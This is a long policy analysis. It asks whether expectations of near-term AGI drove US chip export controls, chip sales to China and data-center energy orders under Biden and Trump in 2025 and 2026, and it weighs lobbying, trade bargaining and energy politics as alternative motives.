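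A simpler reason for publishing on January 13 is that the administration had a week left. Departing governments usually hurry to finish what their successors might drop. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) says officials reportedly consulted Trump's team. That consultation suggests they hoped the rule would survive. They also set the compliance date about four months out, so the new administration could easily drop the rule before companies had to comply. BIS said the delay gave companies time to study the rule and comment on it.

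The rule's publication date provides almost no evidence about whether belief in near-term AGI motivated it. An official who expected AGI during the next presidential term would have had more reason to finish the rule before leaving office, but a departing official who only wanted tighter controls on China would have published it the same week.

### Buchanan's interview with Ezra Klein

The most direct testimony about this period came from Ben Buchanan in March 2025, less than two months after he left the White House. He told Klein in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* that his team had not expected the technology it was preparing for to arrive before Biden left office, and that dealing with it would fall to the next administration, for the sake of national security and economic strength.

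Buchanan's account is better evidence than most recollections because he gave it soon after the events and described what the administration expected as well as what would have justified its policies. Sullivan's later remark about a "distinct possibility" supports the same conclusion, though it is less definite.

Neither statement connects the expectation of AGI to a particular provision of the rule. The "foundation" Buchanan described could have included the diffusion rule, the earlier chip controls, work on energy and hiring AI specialists across government. He told ChinaTalk that agencies had hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024. To show that the belief shaped the rule, a historian would need evidence that officials chose the 12-month gap, the 10^26 threshold or the ban on training in Tier 2 because of when they expected AGI.

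Buchanan also had something to gain from what he said. When he spoke to Klein, the new administration had not yet decided whether to enforce the rule, and the claim that transformative AI was coming within its term was an argument for keeping it. By late 2025 the administration had abandoned the rule, and he was stressing that the case for chip controls did not depend on AGI. This position also helped him, because it could persuade people who doubted that AGI was near. The two statements don't contradict each other, but quoting only one would be misleading.

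His other remarks to ChinaTalk suggest a motive between the two. He said he would never advise a nation to bank its entire future on superintelligence or to give up preeminence in AI. He also said that a lead in computing power "buys us time" but is worth nothing if the country wastes it. He divided competition with China into building the best models, spreading them around the world and using them for national security. The diffusion rule closely matches the first two, since it kept frontier training among allies and let American companies sell the results widely. Someone could hold this view whether they thought AGI was likely, merely possible or irrelevant.

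One adviser can't speak for everyone who approved the rule. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at CSET, told Robert Wiblin on his podcast that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of the export controls. She suggested that officials could support a measure because it would hurt China, without settling its purpose. If she is right, testimony will rarely show which motive decided the matter, though it can show which motives were present.

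### Nvidia, Oracle and Anthropic

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it came out. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, said the administration was trying to "rig market outcomes" and would squander America's technological advantage. He also credited Trump with laying the foundation for American success in AI, so he clearly had the next president in mind. Oracle, which rents out computing power around the world, had objected before publication. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, warned in a company blog post that the rule would hand much of the market to Chinese competitors. Both companies stood to lose sales and assumed a long commercial contest in which market share matters.

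In its March 2025 advice to the White House on the AI Action Plan, Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would emerge by late 2026 or early 2027. The next month it publicly backed the diffusion rule and asked BIS to lower the number of chips that Tier 2 buyers could get without a license and to spend more on enforcement. Anthropic thus linked short timelines to the rule, which BIS had not done in its opening account of the risks.

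Anthropic probably believed AGI was near and also used that belief to advance its interests. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had staked the company on rapid progress, and publishing a dated forecast risked embarrassment if it proved wrong. The forecast also suited the company's interests. Anthropic sells no chips, so it had no chip exports to lose, and limits on Chinese developers would weaken potential competitors. But Anthropic also had a reason to oppose the rule, because the location limits would have applied to Amazon and Google, which invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing power.

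Whether the labs spread the belief to officials depends on which belief is meant. Amodei's work on scaling laws had helped convince Buchanan, so the compute-scaling belief reached the White House from someone who went on to run a lab, but through research published before Anthropic existed. Anthropic's public filings on the diffusion rule came after BIS had issued it, so they can't explain why BIS did so. The company may have made the same case in private earlier, and officials and lab employees knew one another well enough that Chhabra later moved from the White House to Anthropic. Those contacts make influence plausible, but they could equally have formed because the two groups already agreed.

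### The decision not to enforce the rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which Anthropic had supported. BIS said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime. According to Steptoe, the department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The rule's commercial and foreign critics had made similar complaints, but the new president also had partisan reasons to drop a measure his predecessor had issued in his last week in office.

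Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes guidance that BIS issued the same day on chips used to train AI models, on preventing diversion and on the risks of using advanced Chinese chips. The new administration thus kept the aim of stopping China from getting around the controls, but it dropped the country caps, the 12-month gap and the licensing of model weights. Those provisions made the most sense for a government trying to preserve a short lead at the frontier. Dropping them fits the doubts about near-term AGI among Trump's advisers, but they also burdened American companies and friendly governments the most. The administration also promised to write a replacement rule.

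## Chip sales to China in 2025 and 2026, chipmaker lobbying and trade bargaining

In April 2025, a month before the Commerce Department abandoned the diffusion rule, the Trump administration began requiring a license to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay just inside Biden's limits. It reversed that decision in July, approved sales of a far more powerful chip to China in December, and tightened the controls again in November 2026. The same president made all these decisions, so they are more useful for separating motives than the change of administration in January 2025, when the governing party, its donors and its views on AI all changed at once.

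Observers have explained the loosening in three ways: officials doubted that AGI was near and so saw less danger in selling chips, Nvidia persuaded Trump, or Trump traded chips for rare earths and calm relations with Beijing.

### From the H20 to the H200

The April restriction gave Nvidia no grace period to fill existing orders, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025), and the company wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory because the H20 had no other buyers. Yet by late July the administration had assured Nvidia and AMD that it would approve sales of their China chips, Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025) reported.

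In August the two companies agreed to give the government a share of those sales. Some Republicans objected. Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025) quotes John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, warning against a precedent that "incentivizes the government to grant licenses". The White House replied that it could both raise revenue and protect national security.

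In December Trump went much further, allowing the sale of Nvidia's H200 to China on condition that the government receive 25%. By Nvidia's specifications, the H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368 on the measure BIS has used since 2022. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much.

BIS wrote the terms into the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15. Until then officials had presumed that they would refuse such licenses. Now they would consider each application on its merits if it met conditions that included these:

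- The chip scores below 21,000, moves data to and from its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second, and is already on sale in the United States. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.
- Sales to China delay no American orders and take no factory capacity away from American customers.
- The processing power of the chips sent to China is at most half of what American customers have received in the same product.
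- The buyer isn't a military user and screens anyone who rents the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples from each shipment.

BIS also required cloud companies using the chips to get permission before passing on model weights to anyone they had not named in the application. So it still treated trained models as something to control, as Biden's officials had, though now as a condition of selling chips to China.

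The 50% cap keeps China behind the United States in any one product, but it sets no fixed limit on how much computing power China can accumulate. If American customers buy another million H200s, Chinese customers may buy another half million. BIS wrote that it wanted to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding American ones. It did not mention AGI, but its goal assumes that computing power matters a great deal, so BIS still held the compute-scaling belief after the change of administration.

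The new policy also did not mention the 25%, but its testing condition made the money easier to collect. Factories in Taiwan make these chips, and the policy applied only to exports from the United States, so the chips had to enter the country before going to China. Trump's January tariff on advanced chips, which allowed the government to take its 25%, applied when they entered. Officials may also have wanted the laboratories within reach of American law, but neither concern about AGI nor military competition required sending the chips through the United States.

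### What officials approved, and what arrived

License figures are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released those for December 2025 through May 2026. Companies had asked to ship more than 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms, as Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) notes.

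Few of these chips seem to have reached China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that none had arrived by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that the Chinese government had largely declined the chips, preferring to support its own chipmakers and let companies rent American chips abroad.

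As evidence of motive, the approvals matter more than the deliveries, because they show what officials were willing to let happen. Suppose that Alibaba had received its 75,000 chips and used them in a single training run, with each chip performing 10^15 operations a second at 40% efficiency:

10^26 / (75,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 39 days

Alibaba could have trained a model in under six weeks that was as large as those whose weights Biden's officials had wanted to require licenses for. The total for China was more than 17 times the licensed sales that the diffusion rule would normally have allowed to an ordinary Tier 2 country over three years.

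A government that expected AGI within five years and wanted to reach it first would probably not have signed these licenses. Chris McGuire, an official who had worked on the 2022 controls, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips were for companies the Pentagon had designated. His objection was about military links and would hold even if AGI never came.

### Doubts about AGI

Two of Trump's AI advisers publicly dismissed the idea that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan said it had been "effectively proven wrong." David Sacks, the investor who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid takeoff had failed, because the leading models were performing at similar levels instead of one improving itself and leaving the rest behind.

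If one developer can gain a permanent lead, being two years ahead may be decisive, and selling chips to a rival is reckless. A two-year lead matters much less if the leading developers stay close together, and officials can then give more weight to keeping foreign customers on American hardware. Dean Ball described his former colleagues as wanting the world to build on American chips, which fits the second view.

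But doubts about AGI don't explain why the administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and released it in July. Its advisers are unlikely to have believed in near-term AGI in the spring and stopped by the summer. Sacks's post came some weeks after the reversal. He may well have held the same view earlier, but then he would also have held it when the restriction began. Something else must have changed between April and July.

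A Brookings commentary from February 2026 is the best evidence linking doubts about near-term AGI to looser chip controls. It defended the looser controls by arguing that progress toward superintelligence had leveled off.

Later results have made the claim about progress out of date. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without training, and the best AI model scored about 0.5%. In September the foundation measured 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard setup. That gain rules out a plateau, though a single test can't show that superintelligence is near. The commentary also accepts that a blockade makes sense if superintelligence is close, so by its own reasoning faster progress would be a reason for tighter controls.

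The commentary is weak evidence of what officials were thinking. It appeared two months after Trump approved H200 sales, and it offers a justification that he and his department never gave. The January rule makes no claim about how fast AI is progressing. In public, the administration talked about American leadership, revenue and market share. Those are good reasons to sell chips only if one isn't very worried about what the buyer will build with them. The administration's doubts about AGI probably made the sales acceptable without being the reason for them.

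### Nvidia's access to the president

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued publicly against the export controls. In May 2025 he told reporters that they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% and had not stopped China from developing its own technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). He also praised Trump for ending the diffusion rule. That July he met Trump at the White House, and four days later Nvidia announced that it would get its H20 licenses.

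Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Semafor that he thought "some CEOs talked the president into it". Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Huang remained close to both Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It also cites a New York Times report that Lutnick resisted greater limits on sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China.

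Nvidia put much more effort into lobbying Washington than into policing its customers. A New York Times investigation, republished by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, found that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on global trade compliance, and that since 2022 the company had spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding that team. These figures are good evidence of Nvidia's priorities but weak evidence of its influence, since companies also spend heavily on lobbying that fails.

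An episode from April 2025 shows why meetings are weak evidence of influence. NPR reported on April 9 that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. According to Nvidia's filing with securities regulators, the government told the company the same day that it would need a license. The July meeting could be cited as evidence that access works, but the April dinner is evidence against it, so an account that mentions only one of them would be misleading.

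Nvidia also got less than it wanted in January 2026. It had to accept the cap, the testing and the 25%. BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia, AMD and other sellers applied to ship, though companies may have asked for more than they expected to sell.

Lobbying has one advantage over party politics as an explanation for the sales, because Republicans in Congress mostly opposed them. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licenses for such chips, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the same committee that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernization, as The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports. Trump must have had a reason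 strong enough to outweigh his party's objections, and Huang, the Chinese government or both may have supplied one.

### Rare earths and the suspended Affiliates Rule

China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and fighter jets. In April 2025, during the tariff war, it began requiring licenses to export several of them, and American manufacturers soon ran short of magnets. The two governments negotiated over the licenses in May and June. When the H20 sales resumed in July, Lutnick told CNBC that the administration had made the sales part of the trade deal over magnets.

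That statement is unusually good evidence. Lutnick took part in the decision and was speaking within days of it, and admitting to a bargain was awkward because American officials had long maintained that export controls were about security and were not negotiable. He may have been presenting a favor to Nvidia as hard bargaining. But his explanation also accounts for the timing, which doubts about AGI do not. The administration was escalating its dispute with Beijing in April and needed the magnets by July.

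The Affiliates Rule is a cleaner test, because Nvidia had comparatively little to do with it. BIS issued the rule at the end of September 2025. It extended Entity List restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies, so that a listed company couldn't get around them by buying through a subsidiary. China responded on October 9 with much broader controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30, and the White House then announced in a fact sheet that the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year while China suspended its new controls.

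The rule covered exports of every kind, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Suspending it did not require a view on AGI, and lobbying by a chipmaker is a poor explanation for such a broad concession. The exchange shows that Trump was prepared to trade away an export control when Beijing threatened the supply of rare earths, which makes it more believable that he had done so in July.

Trump seems to have kept making concessions to preserve the truce after he signed it. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce added no new names to the Entity List between October 2025 and late November 2026. It also cites a Reuters report from June that the government had held off listing the AI company DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT. The Biden administration had added 140 organizations in December 2024 alone. Trump treated other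 security matters similarly. After meeting Xi in May 2026, he called a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip", as Hindustan Times reports, and the package was still unresolved that November.

Trade bargaining explains the H200 decision less well than the H20 decision. A concession is useful in bargaining only if the other side wants it, and China turned out not to want many H200s. Trump may not have expected that. He may also have been motivated by the government's 25% share of sales, or by Huang's lobbying. No statement links the H200 decision to trade talks as directly as Lutnick's statement about magnets linked the H20 decision, and officials disagreed about what safeguards to attach. The Affiliates Rule had been suspended five weeks earlier, so keeping relations calm was likely part of the reason, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude much more.

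### The November 2026 rule

By 2026 Chinese companies had less need to buy chips because they could rent them, and the rented chips could be better than the ones Trump had agreed to sell. In October 2023 BIS had prohibited exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it hadn't made clear whether this covered a Malaysian data center that rented its chips to a Chinese company. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips abroad, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

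On November 16, 2026, BIS released a rule to close this gap. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the data center will give Chinese companies, or those from other countries under US arms embargoes, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is the chip score added up over all the chips concerned, and an H100 scores about 15,800:

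12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750. That figure also applies to the H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 and differs mainly in memory. The limit applies to linked data centers as a group, so a company can't avoid it by splitting the work among several buildings.

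With the limit of 750 chips, training a model with 10^26 operations would take more than ten years on the assumptions used for Alibaba. A limit ten or twenty times as high would still have made such training impractically slow, so someone who only wanted to keep China from building the most powerful models didn't need one this low. The low limit also catches companies that rent chips to run models for customers or to train small ones. It suits officials who wanted to stop evasion of the controls in general, though a believer in near-term AGI might also choose it to leave a margin for error.

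The rule also added license requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion to China. It exempted American companies in those countries if they met reporting requirements. The United Arab Emirates got separate licensing terms, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Two provisions fit the AGI explanation badly. Data centers that already served Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a license, whereas Nvidia had received no grace period for the H20 in 2025. And when BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule, it removed the rule's license requirement for the weights of the most advanced models, which it called "Super Intelligence" model weights in line with Trump's renaming order. The administration had not been enforcing the requirement, so removing it made little practical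 difference, but officials who had become worried about AGI could have kept it.

An exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies is harder to interpret. BIS reasoned that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security, which would be true whether the threat was AGI, military planning or codebreaking. The exemption also spared some large Chinese companies with customers around the world.

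### Whether the scandal caused the rule

The rule tightening the controls came four days after Huang, Nvidia's most effective advocate, resigned as its chief executive. He had acknowledged a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that American authorities suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American officials also suspected the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, an allegation China called groundless. The timing of the rule suggests that Huang may have been the obstacle to tighter controls.

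The rule's history weakens that inference. Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* described a Commerce Department draft in July 2025 that would have restricted chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand and formally rescinded the diffusion rule. Both provisions were in the final version 16 months later. The draft did not settle how to handle security in overseas data centers, so officials must have developed the limits on remote access later. But they can't have done so in four days, given that the final text ran to 132 pages. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the rule "long-awaited", and Commerce had been promising a replacement for the diffusion rule since May 2025.

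Officials also already knew about Megaspeed. Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and questioned the executive in Singapore that June. The suspected diversion could therefore have been a reason for the rule long before the press covered Huang's private life.

At most, the scandal explains the rule's timing and any late changes to its text. Trump's meeting with Xi, due in Shenzhen that Thursday, could also explain the timing. Trump left for Asia on the day of the release, and Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) observes that he often threatens Beijing over technology or acts against it before such meetings. Because the scandal and the summit fell in the same week, the release date doesn't favor one explanation over the other.

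Commerce stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, an odd thing for a department to announce about its own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of how divided the agencies were. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for action for months, but Trump's courtship of Xi slowed him down, as did advisers who were wary of a commercial fight with Beijing. He got the action he wanted hours before the president's plane took off.

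Bessent's role in this is surprising because he led the economic talks with China and had as much reason as anyone to avoid a quarrel. He may have thought that a tough rule would strengthen his negotiating position in Shenzhen, which would itself be a form of trade bargaining. He was also preparing to discuss the risks of advanced AI there with Vice Premier He Lifeng, including safety testing and a channel for emergencies.

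The scandal more clearly affected the listing of Megaspeed itself. Bessent said on November 13 that Treasury, State, Defense and the U.S. Trade Representative had all wanted the company on the Entity List for months, but that "Commerce has the pen". Commerce added it ten days later. Embarrassment is the best explanation for why Commerce finally acted, since the arguments for listing Megaspeed were old and listing one company takes much less drafting than a worldwide rule. Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive on the day of the listing.

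### Lobbying and beliefs across the two reversals

Much of the loosening in 2025 outlasted Nvidia's influence, which suggests that this influence was not the main reason for it. On November 19, with the scandal still in the headlines, Commerce defended its licensing of H200s under the January rule. The new rule stopped Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power without a license, but they could still apply for older chips for use in China, on terms that give the American government 25%. The rule could even increase Chinese demand for the H200 by making rented chips harder to get. The H200 licensing and the rental rule both make sense for officials who want to decide which chips China gets and on what terms.

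Lobbying probably mattered most at the Commerce Department, where it could have delayed action. Lutnick's department left the draft unfinished for more than a year and kept Megaspeed off the list, and the White House eventually had other people write the rule. But the department might have done the same if it knew that the president wanted no trouble with Xi. Trump suggested on November 16 that delaying the restrictions might have helped to avoid a confrontation. A person familiar with the BIS investigation denied to the Associated Press that Nvidia had intervened in it, and House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether it did. Until documents come out, either lobbying or the president's wishes could fully explain the delay.

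A change in beliefs about AGI could explain the tighter controls, since AI improved very quickly in 2026. The Brookings argument would predict tighter controls once its premise of stalled progress had failed. Trump had also begun to speak of superintelligence that autumn and had created a task force on it. But no official involved is known to have asked for tighter controls because they had revised a forecast. Krishnan and Sacks, who had stated their doubts most plainly, did not write the rule. Bessent, who pushed it through, talked about whether Nvidia had known its client and whether it was selling to "pass-through shell companies". Commerce said the rule was meant to prevent circumvention of existing restrictions, and its oldest parts date from the summer of 2025, when the administration's AI advisers were saying that AGI was not close.

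Trump and Lutnick probably would not have approved 75,000 H200s for Alibaba if they had expected AGI within five years, whatever Huang told them and however badly they needed magnets. But people who doubted near-term AGI restricted the H20 in April 2025, released it in July, and restricted remote access in 2026, so their doubts can't explain why they chose restrictions at some times and sales at others. The state of relations with Beijing explains those choices better than anything else on record, at least for 2025.

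## Orders to speed data centers and power plants, and energy politics

The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about which foreign buyers should get American AI chips, but both wanted more computing power in the United States. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the fear of Chinese supremacy in AI as a rare belief the two presidents shared. A large AI data center can use as much electricity as a city, so each president also had to decide what kind of power to encourage. Biden chose new clean power, while Trump favored gas, coal and nuclear. Their choices are useful evidence of motive, because an official who expects AGI within a few years has much more reason to care how soon a power plant can open than what it runs on.

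### Biden's order of January 14, 2025

Biden signed his order on AI infrastructure, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), the day after BIS issued the diffusion rule. He told the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on their own land and lease them to companies for "frontier AI data centers". He defined these as data centers able to produce a model that roughly matches or surpasses the best of its time.

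His main reason was national security. He wrote that building AI at home would help prevent adversaries from obtaining "powerful future systems" and keep the United States from depending on other countries' infrastructure. He also cited economic competitiveness and leadership in clean energy. He didn't mention AGI or predict what the future systems would be able to do.

The lease terms come closer to what a believer in near-term AGI would want. Companies had to protect model weights and let the government's AI Safety Institute study their models for national security risks. They also had to disclose their investors, and the departments could exclude any they considered a security risk. Applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned for the site. So Biden's officials cared about who would train the best models and whether someone could steal them. The compute-scaling belief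 is enough to explain those concerns, as it was for the diffusion rule.

Other terms had little to do with speed. The departments had to weigh labor standards, effects on local communities and the company's plans to keep other customers' electricity bills from rising. They normally had to accept at least one bid from a group of small or medium-sized firms, if they received a suitable one. The most demanding term required the owner of a data center, once it was running, to have enough *new* clean power to match its consumption hour by hour, so a company couldn't run on coal at night and cancel it out by buying extra solar power at noon.

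A company that finished its data center before its clean power was ready would therefore have had to wait or break the lease. Officials who thought the next two or three years would decide the race to AGI would probably have let it burn gas in the meantime. The departments could have made an exception, because the order required them to impose the lease terms only as far as national security and the public interest allowed. Trump revoked the order before any data center could open under it, so nobody knows whether they would have done so.

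### Trump's orders on the energy emergency, coal and permits

Trump declared an energy emergency on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025), he blamed his predecessor for high prices, an unreliable grid and dependence on foreign energy. He did not mention AI, though he warned that demand would rise "to power the next generation of technology". Some of his instructions would do little for a data center in Texas or Virginia. He told officials to consider waivers for year-round sales of gasoline with more ethanol, and to get more fuel to the Northeast, the West Coast and Alaska.

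His definition of energy included oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat and "the kinetic movement of flowing water", but left out sunlight and wind. In January 2026 he extended the emergency for another year, again citing the reliability of the grid, along with national defense and stalled innovation (Federal Register, 2026).

AI was one of several reasons Trump gave for the coal order of April 8, 2025. In the text in the Federal Register (2025), he wrote that coal would help meet demand from new factories and AI data centers. He also cited jobs, exports, lower electricity costs and coal's ability to work in any weather. One of the order's 12 sections is about data centers, and in it Trump only asks three departments to report on where coal could power them. Most of the rest deals with leasing federal land, finance, exports and steel.

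The July 23 order on permits is the only one of the three that is mainly about AI. Trump signed it on the day he published his AI Action Plan. In *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), he offered faster reviews to data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI, and to the factories, power plants and transmission lines that supply them. He told the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants or tax incentives. Federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost would normally no longer trigger an environmental review.

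Trump presented the order as part of a "golden age for American manufacturing and technological dominance". The order did not distinguish between training the most advanced models and running finished ones for customers, and it dropped Biden's requirements on model weights and safety research. A larger AI industry did not depend on those requirements, but officials worried about a race to AGI would have had good reason to keep them, even while removing the clean-power and labor conditions.

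### What each president already wanted

Both presidents' energy preferences predate their interest in AI. In 2021, Biden set a goal of carbon-free electricity by 2035, and the next year he signed the Inflation Reduction Act, which heavily subsidized clean energy. His data center order extended that policy to a new source of demand. In it, he wrote that the growth of AI infrastructure offered "another vital opportunity" to deploy clean energy, which suggests that AI was partly a way to pursue a goal he already had.

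Trump campaigned on reviving coal in 2016. In 2017 his Energy Department proposed extra payments for power plants that kept 90 days of fuel on site, which in practice meant coal and nuclear plants. The department argued that these plants made the grid more resilient, but federal energy regulators unanimously rejected the plan in January 2018. Data centers for AGI were not part of that debate. In the 2025 coal order, Trump also took up an older dispute by telling the Interior Department to formally end its review of a pause on coal leasing that had begun under Obama in 2016.

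Efforts to speed up permits also have a long history. The fast-track program that Trump opened to data centers comes from a 2015 law. Companies building pipelines, mines and wind farms have complained about slow federal reviews, and members of both parties have tried to shorten them.

Trump would almost certainly have issued the emergency and coal orders without AI, except perhaps for the section on data centers. The order on permits and Biden's order on leases depended on the AI boom, which created much of the demand for data center sites. But a boom in a profitable industry was enough reason to help build data centers, whatever officials thought about AGI.

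### The fuel test

An official who in early 2025 expected AGI within three years should have welcomed every power source that could be ready in that time. The table gives rough construction times, excluding permits and the wait for a grid connection. That wait has often brought the total to about five years for recently completed projects. A developer can sometimes avoid it by building a power plant beside the data center.

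| Source | Rough construction time | Treatment on Biden's federal sites | Treatment in Trump's 2025 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with batteries | 1 to 2 years | Clean power | Not in the emergency order's definition of energy |
| Onshore wind | 1 to 2 years | Clean power | Not in the emergency order's definition of energy |
| Gas | 2 to 3 years, plus a wait for turbines | Clean only with at least 90% of its carbon dioxide captured | Favored |
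| Geothermal | Several years, including exploration | Clean power, with special zones on federal land | Favored |
| Coal, new plant | 4 years or more | Clean only with at least 90% of its carbon dioxide captured | Favored |
| Nuclear, new large reactor | 7 to 10 years or more | Clean power | Favored |

These differences matter a great deal if the chance of AGI is 50% in each three-year period, as assumed earlier for the chip factories. A solar farm that takes a year and a half to build would have about a 71% chance of opening before AGI. A gas plant that takes five years because its turbine arrives late would have about a 31% chance, and a reactor that takes ten years would have about a 10% chance. An official with these expectations would see new nuclear plants as a poor use of political effort, but both presidents supported them.

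Besides leaving solar and wind out of a definition, Trump halted new federal approvals for wind farms on his first day in office. In July 2025, his Interior Department began requiring senior officials to sign off on solar and wind projects that needed its approval. The tax law he signed that month ended the main tax credits for solar and wind projects unless they start construction by July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027. These measures made some of the quickest sources of new power harder to build in the years that would matter most to someone who believed AGI was near.

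Data centers need power all day and night, which is the best argument for Trump's choices. A data center that draws one gigawatt uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. In a sunny state, a solar farm produces on average about a quarter of its maximum output, so the data center would need roughly four gigawatts of panels:

4 gigawatts × 0.25 × 24 hours = 24 gigawatt-hours

If the sun covers the data center's needs directly for eight hours a day, batteries must hold the other 16 gigawatt-hours. That would be a huge installation, and the data center would still need another source after several cloudy days or in midwinter. Gas and coal plants can run whenever an operator needs them. Trump can also point out that a grid that fails in a cold spell endangers people who have never used AI. The Department of Energy's *DOE FY 2027 Budget Brief* makes this case, calling for investment in "baseload power and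 reliable sources" and citing the strain on the grid from data centers, among other things.

Reliability is a good reason to want gas plants, but not to make solar farms harder to build. A gas plant beside a solar farm burns less fuel, and an official in a hurry is better off with some solar power in two years than with none. Batteries also help keep a grid stable, and the tax law kept a credit for them, with limits on Chinese components. This suggests that reliability had some influence.

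Someone who expected AGI by 2028 could have supported two of Trump's energy measures. His deadlines for the tax credits gave solar developers a reason to start quickly, so much of the damage to solar would come after 2027. And in May 2025, days before a coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to stay open, which was quicker than building new capacity. But the department justified the order by the risk of a summer power shortage in the Midwest, and congressional opposition to solar and wind subsidies was mostly about their cost.

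Biden's order does better on the fuel test because it encouraged solar and batteries, but it would have kept companies from using ordinary gas plants to meet the clean-power requirement on federal sites. Each president favored some fast power sources and discouraged others, in line with his party's long-standing positions. This is fairly strong evidence that energy politics, rather than a forecast of AGI, decided which fuels they backed, but much weaker evidence about why they wanted data centers.

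### Deadlines as signs of a short forecast

Biden set a target for companies to start building on federal land by January 1, 2026, and to be running at full capacity by December 31, 2027, slightly less than three years after he signed the order. He gave agencies six weeks to identify sites, and gave companies at most 30 days to submit bids. Two months after the signing, Anthropic predicted powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, so the dates would have suited someone who shared its forecast.

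The two-year target would also have suited officials who didn't expect AGI soon, because two years is a fairly normal time to build a large data center and demand for computing power was already growing fast. The target is therefore only weak evidence that officials expected AGI soon. Internal drafts could make it stronger evidence if they showed that officials had rejected a later date because of an AGI forecast.

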